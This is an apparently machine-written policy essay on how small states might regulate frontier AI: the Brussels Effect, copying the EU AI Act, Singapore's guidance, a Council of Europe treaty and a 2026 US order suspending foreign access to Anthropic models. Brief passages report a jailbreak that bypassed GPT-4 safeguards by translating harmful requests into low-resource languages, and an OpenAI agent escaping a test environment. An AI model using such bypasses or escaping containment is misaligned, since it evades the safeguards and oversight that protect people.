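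Pooling gives each state a reason to wait, because the first to pass the shared rule loses the service until at least four others follow. A group could avoid this by passing laws that take effect only after, say, six members have enacted them, much as treaties take effect after a set number of ratifications. Real developers can also stay and ignore the rule, so pooling works only if the states would block the service. Ten governments have little more leverage than one if none of them would cut off a chatbot that its schools use.

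Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *AI regulation: Competition, arbitrage and regulatory capture*, expect similar pressures on larger countries. Lax national rules encourage companies to look for the most lenient country, and strict but differing rules fragment the market, which may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs. They also expect the high stakes to push governments towards isolation.

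### How the Brussels Effect works

The EU can set global standards without forming a club with other countries. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels Effect, and *Exporting Standards* (2014) gives five conditions for one jurisdiction to set standards for the world. They include a consumer market too large for companies to abandon and officials able to write and enforce detailed rules. The jurisdiction must also choose strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell under laxer ones too. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move away. An investor can take capital to another country, but a company that wants European customers has to sell in Europe.

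The last condition is that production is "non-divisible", meaning one worldwide standard suits the company better than several. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives several reasons for this. Two global companies cannot merge in some countries and stay separate in others. A company may be unable to separate its European data from the rest, or may find that separate versions cost too much. Some firms could offer separate versions but don't want customers elsewhere to learn that Europeans get better protection.

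No small state meets the first condition, and few meet the second. Small states receive the Brussels Effect in one of two forms. In the de facto form, companies change what they do worldwide. In the de jure form, other legislatures adopt EU-style rules, often because exporters that already meet the EU standard lobby their own governments to impose it on local competitors. Such lobbying over frontier models is unlikely in a small state because it has no local developer. Greenleaf warns in *EU AI Act* that people also use "Brussels Effect" for the direct application of EU law to foreign companies, which is a separate matter.

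*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that the theory began as a description and became a claim that Europe has a right to rule. The objection is unfair to Bradford's 2014 article, which says that foreign companies and governments mostly adjust reluctantly, but it is a reasonable complaint about politicians who treat foreign compliance as approval.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the conditions to the AI Act two years before the EU adopted it. They expected a de facto effect where separate versions would require "early forking", or changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of software. They therefore thought the effect likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal software, but less likely for credit scoring and many government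 systems, whose markets are more regional. So bank customers and benefit claimants in Barbados can't count on European rules to protect them from a locally supplied system.

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other countries to copy parts of the Act, especially those that trade heavily with the EU. Four countries outside Europe's sphere of influence, none of them small, have since passed comparable laws. The Commission's proposal did not yet cover frontier models, but Siegmann and Anderljung guessed that the developers of these models would want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default.

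### Can a developer split its compliance by country?

Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI compliance meets Bradford's last condition. Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that it mostly does not. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. This costs little because the model, the expensive part, already exists. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

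Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, argued that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice all apply to the model, not to the products built on it. On this argument, making a separate version of the model for each market would be so costly that the code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it.

Each account fits some of the duties better than others.

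| EU requirement | Does it help people in Samoa without a Samoan law? |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities and reducing the risk | Yes, if the developer fixes the problem in the model it sells everywhere |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Yes |
| Filters that run alongside the model | Only if the developer keeps them on in Samoa |
| Documents for companies that build on the model | Only if the developer shares them there |
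| Incident reports to the AI Office | Indirectly, if the office acts on them |

X's response to the Grok scandal shows how easily a company can limit the third kind of protection to certain places, since it blocked some images only where they were illegal. The EU's AI code of practice also covers only its signatories. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that developers who refuse to sign must still obey the Act but may choose how to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

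There is little sign that the EU AI Act has changed smaller developers' documents worldwide. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, and found few explicit references to the Act. Those that exist mostly concern who is responsible, often the downstream user, and some assert that the Act does not apply. A developer can comply without mentioning the Act, so the study does not measure compliance, but it suggests that a software firm in Fiji will learn little about European safety testing from the page where it downloads a model.

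A small state could copy only the duties that bring it no benefit when developers comply with them elsewhere. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that the EU should require a standard summary of each safety evaluation, covering the version tested, the evaluators' access, their methods and the hazards they looked for. A regulator elsewhere could then use the summary to judge whether the tests were good enough without repeating them. Christoph thinks this would appeal most to countries that import AI. If the EU adopts such a format, Mauritius could require developers to send it the same file. Developers might object on grounds of confidentiality, but they would have little reason to object to the cost.

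### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks that countries without a frontier developer should stop trying to regulate frontier development. In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code is an effective tool, but argues that a developer could enlist the US government to press the EU to drop any requirement that became a real burden. He also doubts that the code adds much to California's law.

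Leicht argues that this kind of regulation works best the first time, while few politicians are watching. Mid-level officials could entrench the GDPR before opposition formed. AI is now a matter of national power, and the US government closely watches who regulates its companies. A country that tries to regulate them anyway uses up scarce bargaining power on a benefit for the whole world, and the advocates who urged it to do so lose credibility at home.

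Leicht thinks these countries should instead work on problems that their own governments can tackle. One is protection against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. Another is what happens to workers if AI moves their income to American companies, which their governments may be unable to tax. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

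Events partly support Leicht on enforcement. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act after pushback from large technology companies, and notes that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. It also notes support for the delay within the EU, so American pressure was not the only cause. The AI Office has sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic since its powers began in August, which counts against Leicht, but answering questions is a small burden for a developer. Leicht's prediction will be properly tested when the Commission orders a company to change a model or pay a fine.

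Schwab and colleagues reply that countries without a frontier developer cannot write binding treaties for the laboratories on their own, but can build supporting arrangements for international agreements, such as shared definitions and incident-reporting channels. Their survey of twenty jurisdictions can't refute Leicht, because it records texts but not their effects on developers.

In an online discussion of the essay, Anthonio Oladimeji objected that Leicht has in mind places like Canada, Britain and the EU, which have working institutions and enough economic weight that the people who make decisions about frontier AI consider their interests. Many small states lack both. That weakens Leicht's warning about wasted leverage, because Samoa has hardly any and Washington is unlikely to retaliate against a Samoan statute. It also gives even less reason to expect that statute to change a frontier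 model. Much of the work Leicht recommends, such as preparing banks for AI-assisted fraud, would also need local rules, which a small state could copy.

### What a copying state gives up

The first loss is control over what the rule means. The Commission's guidelines and the EU's courts settle disputed terms in the EU AI Act. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice also have a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which the European Commission says exists to make sure signatories apply the code coherently. As a signatory, OpenAI therefore has a regular channel to the officials who interpret the rule, which a Caribbean government that copied the Act word for word would not have.

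Judges in the copying state are free to read the words differently, as Legrand would expect. But each new reading, like the local changes in the fourth row of the invented example, requires the developer to do something extra for one small market, so the state loses some of the benefit of cheap compliance.

Copied rules can also miss what matters locally. In 2023, researchers at Brown University bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 79% of attempts by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Developers have improved their safeguards since, but a regulator in Samoa would still want test results in Samoan, and the EU's rules don't require them. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that other countries could also adopt the text of the EU's AI Act in a way that undermines the values the EU hoped to spread with it.

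The third loss is harder to measure because it consists of proposals that nobody makes. The Pacific Islands Forum wrote its principles on traditional knowledge and energy use when no neighbour had an AI statute for it to copy. If its members choose the EU's text when they discuss a full framework in 2027, their officials will probably spend the meeting on exemptions and dates. This is a loss only where a government has its own ideas and people to develop them. A state with two drafters and a backlog of bills may have no AI proposal to give up.

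### What it gains

If the states coordinate, copying can create the pooled market in the invented example. A shared source text is the easiest way to get ten identical rules, since no government has to accept a neighbour's draft. The Commonwealth's promised model frameworks could be that text, but only if members adopt them without making their own improvements.

Copying an existing rule also gives a small regulator credibility. When an official in Mauritius asks a developer for a document that the EU already receives, the company cannot easily call the request unreasonable or technically impossible. Bradford describes copying as a way for countries with fewer resources to outsource regulation to "a more resourceful and experienced agency", and notes that foreign regulators sometimes bring their own cases after an EU investigation alerts them to a problem.

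The time saved by copying a statute could be worth more than the statute itself. If copying frees one of Samoa's few drafters for several months, that person could study what local ministries buy or join an international negotiation. But the finance ministry might treat the saving as a reason not to replace the next drafter who leaves.

Small states can also test rules quickly. The EU took more than three years to agree on the AI Act, while Mauritius put its data protection law into force within weeks of passing it. A small state could copy a rule, change one part and publish the results. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the AI Act's influence abroad is better described as governments learning from one another's experiments than as the Brussels Effect. But other governments can learn from a trial only if the developers stay and somebody measures the outcome, and the smallest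 states have trouble with both.

### Singapore writes its own

Singapore has copied little from other jurisdictions on AI and has worked hard to make its own guidance easy for others to use. In 2022 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched AI Verify, a toolkit companies can use to check an AI system against eleven principles and produce a report for their customers. Software measures properties such as fairness and robustness, and the company answers questions about its procedures. IMDA released the code publicly in 2023 and set up a foundation to develop it, with Google, IBM and Microsoft among the first members. Project Moonshot, a second tool for testing large language models, followed in 2024.

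Also in 2023, IMDA and NIST, the American standards agency, published a "crosswalk" that matches the parts of AI Verify to NIST's framework for managing AI risk. A company that has followed one can see how much of the other it has already covered. Singapore kept its own text while keeping compliance costs low, which states that write separate rules normally cannot do.

Singapore has also tested models for local problems. In late 2024 IMDA ran a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries tried to draw out cultural stereotypes from four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, in English and their own languages. Singapore was also early to issue guidance on AI agents, which can take actions such as making payments or changing records. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, decide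 in advance when a human must approve a step, test the agent before and after launch, and tell users what it can do.

Singapore and Rwanda, a larger country of about 14 million people, published an *AI Playbook for Small States* in September 2024. It collects the experience of members of the Forum of Small States' digital arm on governance and on matters such as finding skilled staff and data. It contains no draft law, so a government's use of it may not show in its statutes.

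Singapore's record amounts to real influence over what other governments write about AI. ASEAN organised its guide under Singapore's four headings, and Brunei followed ASEAN. Singapore also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which works on methods for testing advanced models. Of the members Christoph lists, it is the only country with fewer than 10 million people.

Singapore has had much less success with compliance, mainly because it has asked for so little. Developers do not have to run AI Verify or change a model because of the results. The agent framework is for organisations that use agents, and it would not have bound OpenAI when one of its agents escaped a test environment in July. Guidance that companies welcome may also tend to match what they would have done anyway. Few other small states could repeat the approach, since Singapore is one of the richest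 countries in the world.

### Who negotiated the Council of Europe convention?

Small states can influence the rules more formally through a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. About thirty of its 46 members have fewer than 10 million people, and a Swiss official, Thomas Schneider, chaired the committee that wrote the text. The EU and eleven non-member states also took part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

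Costa Rica and Uruguay took part without an AI statute to offer as a model, while Singapore, which had published guidance for years, did not take part. Participation evidently depended more on ties with the Council and a willingness to send officials than on having written original rules. No Caribbean Community member or Pacific island state took part, and Schwab and colleagues note that no country from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia did either. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

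Small states made up more than half of those negotiating the treaty, but their numbers gave them little influence over the question that matters most for frontier AI, which was whether the treaty would cover private companies. The United States and some of its allies wanted it to cover only public bodies. Under the compromise, each state must apply the treaty to its public authorities but may choose whether to apply its duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". States may also exclude national security. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, got much of what it wanted.

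States that join the convention sit in its Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the convention and consider amendments. Copying the EU AI Act gives a state no similar role. Countries that did not negotiate the convention can join only by invitation once it is in force, and they must accept the text as it stands. Joining would still be better for Barbados than only copying a statute, if it can spare someone to attend the meetings.

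### The order of 12 June 2026

A developer's home government can cut off foreign access to its models, and neither copied laws nor treaties have so far limited that power. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Its older models stayed available.

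Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It replied that the method found only minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as new in treating the model itself as controlled technology and remote use as an export. Three of the department's earlier opinions had indicated that using cloud software from abroad was not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

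On 26 June the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

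The episode was a kind of Washington Effect, which Siegmann and Anderljung had thought unlikely because they did not expect the United States to legislate more strictly than the EU. Within hours, a single letter, without any legislation, changed what people in every country could use, because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in time. In that sense the service was non-divisible, even though companies routinely switch features off country by country.

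Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but British users still lost the model along with everyone else. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure that they needed to control better. A small state that had copied the entire EU AI Act would have been no better off, because its law could take a model away from its residents but could not make the United States allow the export.

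Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the department can withdraw access again. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the US government finished a "voluntary" framework for frontier models in August without publishing it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that alignment with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and recommends that middle powers coordinate instead.

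In Singapore, SUTD's *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* treats the order as a warning for banks, hospitals and public services that depend on foreign models. They can keep a second supplier or run a model whose weights they have already downloaded, since no foreign government can switch that model off. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that governments commit to buying from one another's suppliers so that independent suppliers have guaranteed customers, but few small states have a supplier to offer. A purchasing contract that requires notice of changes would not have helped on 12 June, because Anthropic itself had no advance notice.
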